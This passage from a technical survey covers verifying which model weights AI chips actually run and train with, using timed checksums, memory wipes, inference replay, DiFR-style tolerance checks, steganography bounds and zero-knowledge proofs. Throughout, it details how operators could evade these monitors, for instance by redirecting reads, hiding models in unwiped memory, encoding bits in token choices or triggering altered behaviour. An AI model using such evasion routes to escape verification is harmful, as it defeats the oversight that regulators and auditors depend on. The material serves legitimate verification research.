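Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, address this kind of substitution by timing a small program that any extra instruction would measurably slow. They built their system for the A100, the generation before the H100. An Intel SGX enclave (a TEE for part of a program) on the host sends the program random challenges, and the program answers each with a checksum over its own code. The enclave checks each checksum and measures how long the GPU took.

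An attacker who alters the program can keep the original code elsewhere in memory and redirect the checksum's reads to it, but this takes extra instructions. The program already uses all the GPU's processing units and as many registers (its fastest storage) as possible, so the extra instructions have to use slower memory. Reading a register takes about 4 clock cycles, while reading the next-fastest memory takes about 30. The altered program should therefore either give a wrong checksum or exceed the time limit.

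Once the enclave accepts the results, it trusts the small program. The program agrees on a secret key with the enclave and hashes the user's software before running it. It could presumably also hash the weights in HBM, and so serve as the trusted hashing program described at the start of this section without relying on a secret key inside the GPU.

Ivanov and colleagues make several assumptions that an operator might violate. The attacker must not have a faster way to compute the checksum, so the researchers had to write GPU machine code directly, although NVIDIA doesn't document it. The enclave must also have the exact GPU model and clock speed. The program has to run on the fastest GPU available, because an operator who secretly added a newer one could use it to compute the checksum in time. The researchers also assume that the GPU's driver, Intel's enclave and the GPU hardware are trustworthy.

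Researchers had already built timed self-checks for CPUs, and work on them continues outside GPUs; for example, *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) uses timing to look for malware. For model weights, Cankaya lists "memory pinging" as an optional addition to his network taps, which suggests a check of this general kind.

### Filling the rest of the memory

Timed challenges can also show that a chip's memory contains nothing else. The verifier has the operator fill the memory with known data and then asks for random parts of it. If the operator returns them all in time, there should be no room for an undeclared model. Cryptographers call this a proof of secure erasure.

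samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, a post from the engineering firm Amodo Design, describes experiments with this method. Sending the data over the network would be slow, since a rack can hold about 500 TB and would take two to three hours to fill at 400 gigabits a second. The team therefore had the machine generate the data itself from a seed. A cheater could then delete the data and generate it again during a challenge, so the team arranged it as a graph of hashes:

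L(n) = H(n, labels that n depends on)

L(n) is the label stored at location n, and H is a hash function. To recompute a deleted label, the machine first has to recompute the labels it depends on. The team keeps only labels that take many steps to rebuild.

Generating all the discarded labels takes a lot of computation. Filling 130 GiB with a single graph would take about 61 hours, because it requires 9.1 trillion hashes, over 2,000 times as many as the memory can hold. Splitting the memory into chunks with smaller graphs is much faster. The team estimated from measurements on a server with H200 GPUs that wiping the memory of one GB200 tray would take 43 minutes, not counting disks.

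The time limit determines how small the graphs can be. The team assumed that a response takes at most 1 millisecond, enough time for the CPU to compute 40,900 hashes. They designed the graphs so that rebuilding a label takes at least 65,536 hashes. A cheater with hardware about 60% faster than the team assumed could rebuild labels in time. Doubling the number of steps would fix this and, by the team's scaling rule, would add only about 13% to the work.

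Disks are the main obstacle because they are slow to fill. A 1 TB drive slowed to an average of 160 MiB/s and took about an hour and a half to fill. At that speed, the 15 TB of disks in a GB200 system would take over 24 hours, although writing to several at once might help. The machine also has to fill everything at the same time, or the operator could move a hidden model from one disk or tray to another. These estimates are preliminary. The post corrects an earlier version that left out part of the security requirement, and the team hasn't yet calculated how long the challenges take.

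A wipe is most useful just before a monitored load. Switching a chip off clears its HBM but not the disks, whereas a full wipe would remove hidden models from both. The team hopes to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped per system, but 1 GiB can still hold about 2 billion weights at 4 bits each, or twenty of the 50 MB adapters described earlier.

The verifier could also keep part of the memory filled while the model runs. An 80 GB H100 has 20 GB left after loading the example model, but it needs some of that for intermediate results when serving users. If the verifier left 8 GB free, the operator could hide a model there with up to 16 billion 4-bit weights.

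The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Result so far | How an operator might pass dishonestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duddu and He | Intel, NVIDIA and the attested program | Hashed models of 7–9 billion weights in about a minute | Attack the TEE physically |
| Dhar and colleagues | The accelerator and its firmware | Less than 0.1% slowdown on Llama models | Make a valid MAC for another model, if the operator has the key |
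| Petrie and Aarne, reading by DMA | The reading device and the path to HBM | Proposal | Redirect reads to a clean copy |
| Zhang and colleagues, AttestLLM | The TEE and the operating system | Tests on models with up to 15 billion weights | Change one layer for a short time |
| Monfared and colleagues | Neither the host nor the GPU's software, but the timing assumptions | A gap of over 350 ms for 60 GB | Have an identical GPU respond |
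| Ivanov and colleagues | The enclave, the driver and the GPU hardware | Working prototype on an A100 | Use a faster GPU |
| samdorey | The timing assumptions | An estimated 43 minutes per tray without disks | Hide data in memory that the wipe misses |

### A correct copy that the chip does not use

Even a perfect check that the expected weights are in memory would not show that the chip uses them, because it could still answer with a second model in its free memory or apply an adapter without altering the stored copy. More frequent checks do not solve this, because the stored copy stays the same. The verifier needs evidence about which weights the chip reads when it computes. Some of the systems above provide part of that evidence, but they require trust in more components.

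AttestLLM addresses the risk that a reseller could keep the watermarked model only for the checks and run another one the rest of the time. A hypervisor tracks the running model's memory pages and stops the model if they change or if someone adds an adapter. But AttestLLM assumes that the operating system reports those pages honestly. In a data centre, the operator normally controls the operating system, so the method would need a trusted operating system to work there.

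Ascend-CC restricts what the chip can run by checking the list of tasks before they start. It also gives the whole accelerator to one user at a time, partly because large models filled over 90% of the 910A's memory in Dhar and colleagues' tests. Neither measure stops an operator who has the provider's key from approving a task list that uses a second model.

Petrie's chiplet could help because it would monitor which parts of memory the chip reads. A chip constantly rereads the model it is using, so the lack of reads would expose an idle copy of the registered weights. The operator could disguise the idle copy by reading it unnecessarily. But each extra pass would occupy the chip's memory bandwidth for about 0.02 seconds, as long as a real pass, which would use up much of the time saved by running a smaller model.

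Timing can at least show that the chip is busy. Monfared and colleagues timed matrix calculations on an H100. The calculations took 2.3 seconds on average when nothing else was running, 3.8 seconds alongside a 7-billion-parameter model, and 4.7 seconds alongside a 72-billion-parameter one. A verifier could use this delay to catch a chip working when its operator had declared it idle, but the delay does not identify the weights in use.

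## Can recorded inputs and outputs show which weights were used?

A hash recorded at loading and a memory check two hours later do not show which weights produced the answers in between. The answers are more direct evidence. If the verifier has a trustworthy record of a prompt and its answer, it can run the registered model on the same prompt and compare the output with the recorded answer. Researchers call this replay, or re-execution.

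A chip that repeats a computation gives the same output if four things stay the same:

y = F(S, x, c, r)

Here y is the output, S is what the chip's memory holds at the start (including the weights), x is everything that arrives during the work, c is the code, and r is any randomness the code uses. The prover commits to all of these as the work happens. Later, the verifier picks some outputs at random, and the prover must supply the data behind them so that someone can repeat the computation.

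Suppose a link monitor's hash shows that the 60 GB example model crossed the link at 9:00, and the monitor also hashes a prompt and its answer at 9:40. The first hash identifies only what went into the chip. If the verifier challenges the 9:40 answer, an isolated computer loads the registered copy of the model, checks its hash and runs the prompt. A matching answer supports the claim that the chip used the registered weights, because those weights produce that answer. If the operator had answered with a smaller model in the free memory, added an adapter, or trained the weights at 9:20, a long answer would probably differ somewhere from the recomputed one.

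Replay works however the weights got into the chip, including over NVLink or by decompression. The load record is still useful because replay requires the exact copy of the weights, down to the number format, and the hash identifies that copy. The record also shows models that entered the chip but produced none of the recorded outputs.

### From a recorded answer to a verdict

Cankaya's cluster system does this in five steps: capture, commitment, challenge, re-execution and disclosure. In the first three, as described earlier, taps hash all the traffic and the prover later supplies the data behind randomly chosen hashes. For re-execution, the prover must also supply the details needed to repeat the computation. The isolated computers then compare their verdicts and release a short result, which may be only the challenged hashes if they found no problem.

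Cankaya wants at least three of these computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, with different hardware and software. Large models need fast accelerators that neither side can fully trust. A small trusted device therefore gives the accelerator the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed answer, so the accelerator can't simply copy it.

The prover fails the challenge outright if it can't produce the data or if the data doesn't match its hash. If the isolated computers disagree with one another, no result leaves the room and the disagreement leads to an investigation.

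The remaining failure is a replay whose output differs from the recorded one. The operator may have used other weights, but it may also have declared the wrong software version, or a component may have failed. This mismatch matters most for identifying weights, but it is the hardest failure to interpret because two honest runs of the same model can produce different outputs.

### Why two honest runs differ

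Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4, rounds this to 100, and ends up with 100 again after the second addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

A GPU splits long sums among thousands of processing units, and different chips and programs split them differently, which can slightly change the result. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a calculation on two matrices should equal exactly 1. An A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905.

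These errors can build up until they change a word in the output. Wimbauer and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B with the same weights on two setups and asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The model gave "Yes" a probability of 38% on an A100 with one set of software and 56% on an H100 with different software, which changed the more likely answer.

Even the same machine can give different answers to the same prompt, because servers process requests in batches and the batch size affects how the GPU splits its sums. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen-3-235B received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, despite always choosing the most likely token. In mixture-of-experts models, which weights process each token can also depend on other requests in the batch.

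Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, and the rest of the answer may have little in common with the original. A verifier that required identical answers would therefore accuse many honest operators unless it could reproduce the rounding.

### Reproducing the rounding

One remedy is to make every machine add in the same order. According to Cankaya, a system called Verde does this for language models on several types of NVIDIA GPU. It controls the order of floating-point operations and uses 32-bit numbers, so each GPU rounds the same way and the results match bit for bit. But AI chips are much slower with 32-bit numbers than with the shorter formats operators normally use.

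In another remedy, the operator runs its usual software and the verifier imitates it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) presents evidence that the differences come from rounding decisions that software can predict and reproduce by simulating the GPU. Cankaya wrote a proof-of-concept simulator and has demonstrated it on Qwen3 4B, but he has not yet optimised it for speed.

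For this to work, the operator has to record:

- the exact type of chip
- the weights, in the number format in use
- how it divides the model among chips, both for reading prompts and for writing answers
- the versions of its software, and any custom kernels
- the batch size at each pass through the model

Only the batch size changes during normal service. At 50 passes a second and 4 bytes per entry, recording it takes 200 bytes a second, or about 17 MB a day per chip. If the other requests in a batch affect the result, the operator has to record the whole batch. Replaying one customer's request then means opening the others' prompts too.

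An operator might declare the wrong chip or software to excuse a mismatch. A method from Wimbauer and colleagues could test such declarations by identifying the software and GPU from a model's answers alone. With random sampling switched off, it was right every time across 30 combinations and needed at most a few hundred well-chosen prompts per model. With sampling on, its average accuracy for the GPU type fell to between 58% and 78%. It also needs a reference copy of each combination, which would be hard to get for a company's private software.

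### Checks that tolerate small differences

Honest runs differ, so Karvonen and colleagues test whether a difference is larger than rounding can explain. Their main method, Token-DiFR, requires the server and verifier to share a random seed. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and many serving programs add random noise to the scores and pick the token with the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so a verifier with the same seed should almost always pick the same token.

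Suppose the scores for "yes" and "no" are 2.0 and 1.9, and the noise adds 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so the verifier expects "no". If the operator's answer was "yes", the gap is 0.1, which might be due to rounding. A gap of 5 would be very hard to explain by rounding. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with the range it has measured on honest machines.

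The check takes little work for either side. The operator sends only the seed, and the verifier can run the model over a finished answer in a single pass, often three to five times as fast as generating it. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each of nine configurations. They measured accuracy by AUC, where 1 means the test separates honest from altered runs perfectly and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. They counted only settings that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest samples.

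| Method | Evidence it needs | Tokens to detect 4-bit weights | Tokens to detect an 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Tokens and the seed | About 300 | About 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Activation-DiFR | A short fingerprint of the model's internal values | 2 to 4 | About 4 to 20 |

The cache in the last column holds intermediate results from earlier tokens. Storing it in 8 bits, one of the subtlest changes tested, saves memory without changing the weights. Token-DiFR needs many tokens because a slightly altered model still produces the same token more than 95% of the time.

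Activation-DiFR detects changes sooner because it compares activations, the model's internal values, which differ even when the chosen token is the same. The operator compresses the activations by multiplying them by a random matrix and saves the result as a fingerprint. The fingerprint shows that the registered model could have processed the text, but not that it generated it. An operator could generate an answer with a cheaper model and then run the registered model over it to get the fingerprint. Having to run both models removes most of the benefit of cheating, but perhaps not all of it, because processing finished text is faster than generating it.

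TOPLOC is an earlier method of the same kind. It records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and their positions. According to Karvonen and colleagues, its single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantisation. When they fitted a threshold to each model in their own tests, TOPLOC could detect 4-bit weights from few tokens. But in the hardest case it needed 32 bytes per token, while Activation-DiFR needed 7.25.

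Small changes are harder to detect when the hardware is mixed. When the honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B came from both A100 and H200 GPUs, Token-DiFR's standard score could no longer reliably detect a slight increase in randomness (a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0). A different way of combining the scores fixed this. Karvonen and colleagues also left one honest serving program out of the main comparison because its differences were as large as those from an 8-bit cache. A verifier's error rates depend on whether it decides to count that program as honest.

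Without the seed, a verifier can only check how likely the answer is under the registered model. This check needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect some changes, such as quantisation, and it is easy to defeat. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the altered model's temperature to match the expected average, the check did little better than chance.

The smallest weight change tested was rounding to 4 bits, which alters nearly every weight. None of the nine configurations used a fine-tuned model, an adapter or an edited layer, so the results don't show the smallest change from retraining that the method can detect.

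### How much can an answer hide?

A tolerant check allows the hidden messages described earlier, because the operator can send one bit by choosing between two acceptable tokens. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 proposal, proposes measuring how much information could be hidden this way. All traffic passes through a verifier's interlock, which records commitments to the encrypted data. The prover must then show that a randomly chosen output is close to what a permitted computation would predict from the recorded inputs.

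The usual measure of what remains unexplained is:

unexplained bits = −log₂(q₁) − log₂(q₂) − … − log₂(qₙ)

Each q is the probability that the permitted computation gives one output token once the verifier knows the seed. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the total, and one with probability 0.5 adds one bit. If 98 of 100 tokens have a probability of 0.999 and the other two have 0.5, the total is about 2.1 bits. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, 100 freely chosen tokens could carry about 1,700 bits.

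The proposal includes a plan for a prototype but no measurements in its summary of the work. The closest measured bounds come from Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, who wanted to stop a thief from hiding a model's weights in its answers. They flag any answer that is too unlikely given the seed, and prove a limit on what the remaining answers can carry:

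chance of getting n secret bits out ≤ 2^(ℓτ − n)

Here ℓ is the number of tokens and τ is the number of unexplained bits allowed per token. With 1,000 tokens and a limit of 0.1 bits per token, an accepted answer has probability at least 2^−100. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most 2^100 answers can be accepted, and choosing among them conveys at most 100 bits. The chance of getting 110 bits out is at most 2^−10, or about 1 in 1,000.

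On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues limited the hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. A thief who could otherwise take a 1 TB model in a day would need more than 200 days. The false-alarm rate is unclear, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 10^−2 (1%), while the introduction gives 10^−2% (0.01%). If the rate applies to whole answers, a provider that sends a million answers a day could have up to 10,000 false alarms a day by the first figure, or 100 by the second.

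These bounds help with the exclusivity claim indirectly, by limiting how much of another model's work could have left the chip. They don't show that the chip ran no other model. At the rate assumed earlier, a chip sends 8 KB of answers a second, and 0.5% of that is 40 bytes a second. At that rate, an 8 GB model would take more than six years to leave, a 50 MB adapter about two weeks, and the 40 KB record of a seed-based training run 17 minutes. Text from a second model could leave at about 10 tokens a second.

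The limit applies only to answers that would pass the check, and a verifier that samples doesn't check every answer. If it replays 1% of answers, an operator could fill 19 answers of 1,000 tokens each with the 40 KB record and escape detection 83% of the time. Hiding data in 300 answers would cut the chance of escape to about 5%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a steady leak but will usually miss a small, one-off leak.

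The operator must also not be free to choose the seed. Otherwise, it could generate an answer with each of 1,000 seeds and send the one that suits it, conveying about 10 bits per answer without any token looking wrong. The verifier could prevent this by supplying the seeds or requiring the operator to commit to them before the prompts arrive.

### Replaying a training run

The idea of replaying training to check compliance with AI rules goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his scheme, a chip's firmware occasionally hashes the weights in the chip's memory and records the hash for an inspector to read later. The developer keeps a record of its training runs. When an inspector asks about a hash, the developer has to show which run produced those weights, and the inspector repeats parts of that run. A hash that matches no declared run is evidence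 of hidden training.

Later proposals add more commitments and rely less on the chip's firmware. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, described one for ordinary dense models. Before training starts, the developer publishes:

H( H(training specification), root of the data, root of the initial weights )

At every step, the GPUs also hash six sets of intermediate numbers from each layer, and network taps hash the messages between servers. The developer can't alter these records afterwards, and it doesn't learn which steps the auditor will check until the records are final. When the auditor challenges a step, the developer loads the weights saved for that step and reruns it.

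The weights take up the most storage. Each copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 810 GB, so saving the weights at each of the last 100 steps takes 81 TB, and saving them at every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81 PB. The alternative is to save occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps between them, which also requires the optimiser's state and exactly reproducible training.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making training reproducible slows it by 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. When several GPUs share the work within each layer, the available settings for exactly reproducible results cut the bandwidth between them by 64–89%. The proposed fix is a custom kernel that hasn't been written yet. The taps can't capture NVLink traffic inside a server, and the design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning.

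Sampling gives weaker assurance for a training run than for a month of answers, because a single false step can replace the whole model, while a false answer does little harm. A verifier that replays 300 of 100,000 steps has a 0.3% chance of picking the false one. An isolated computer could compare successive checkpoints and replay the interval in which the weights changed most, although an operator could spread the change over many steps.

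### Proofs that need no replay

A zero-knowledge proof would let the verifier check an answer without anyone opening the data in an isolated room. The prover commits to the weights, then proves mathematically that these weights turn a given prompt into a given answer. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights, though most current systems make the model's architecture public.

Its drawback is cost. In 2023 Shavit judged that such techniques could not efficiently handle long sequences of updates to billion-parameter models. Cankaya and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the progress of three systems, called ZKML, zkLLM and VeriLoRA:

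| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time for one proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One run of a model | 81 million parameters | About an hour on 128 CPU cores |
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds on an A100 |
| VeriLoRA | One step of training an adapter | 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds on an A100 |

Whether 803 seconds is too long depends on how many proofs the verifier wants. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, plus 23 days to prepare commitments. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token. Cankaya assumes one proof for the whole answer and checks only a sample of answers. One GPU can then produce about 108 proofs a day. If 100 GPUs produce proofs for a day and none fails, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the answers broke the rules,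 even for a fleet of 200,000 GPUs.

Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long for a model 100 times as large, so the same assurance would need 1,000 GPUs. This estimate is at best a rough guide, because it extrapolates a trend measured on models of up to 13 billion parameters to one with 1.3 trillion.

Rounding is a problem here too. These systems compute with whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. This barely affects the quality of the model's predictions, but it can still change a few tokens, so the proof has to include a tolerance like DiFR's. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the GPU's actual arithmetic instead, and think a deployable proof of concept is possible within about three years. They estimate a training overhead of 2–10%, not counting the work of producing the proofs, but nobody has yet tested the full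 design.

### What replay cannot settle

Replay can only check recorded outputs. A chip could answer every prompt with the registered model, train a second model in its spare time and keep the result in HBM, and every sampled answer would still pass. The verifier would therefore also need to account for the chip's time. If the example model can make 50 passes a second and the recorded answers account for only 30, then 40% of the chip's capacity is unexplained, and the chip may have been idle or doing other work.

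Power use could help tell these apart. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) uses a record of a chip's power draw to derive an upper limit on hidden computation. The paper leaves open how well such measurements work against an operator who tries to defeat them. An operator could also exaggerate its declared work to cover the hidden work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several ways to do this, such as claiming more runs of a job than actually took place, or declaring a job whose outputs can be predicted with less computation than running it would take.

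Two different models can also give the same output for every sampled prompt. Suppose an operator has altered a model so that it behaves differently only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and one request in a million contains it. Checking 10,000 random requests would have only a 1% chance of including one with the phrase. Recording the model's internal values would help. A dense model uses nearly all its weights for every token, so most edits would change those values even when the answer stayed the same. Cankaya suggests hashing these values as additional evidence. But a hash is useful only if the verifier can reproduce the rounding exactly, and a check that allows for small differences might miss a small edit.

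An honest operator may fail the replay if an answer reused cached results from a conversation that the record doesn't include. But if the verifier lets operators fill such gaps afterwards, a dishonest operator can explain almost any output. It could take an answer from an unregistered model and claim that the missing input was an instruction to repeat that exact text. The registered model would then repeat the text during the replay, and the outputs would match.

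Committing to the inputs beforehand prevents this excuse, but an operator could still actually send the instruction, with text that an unregistered model wrote on another machine. The registered weights would then have produced the answer, as the operator claims, and only someone who read the prompt would see that it already contained the answer.
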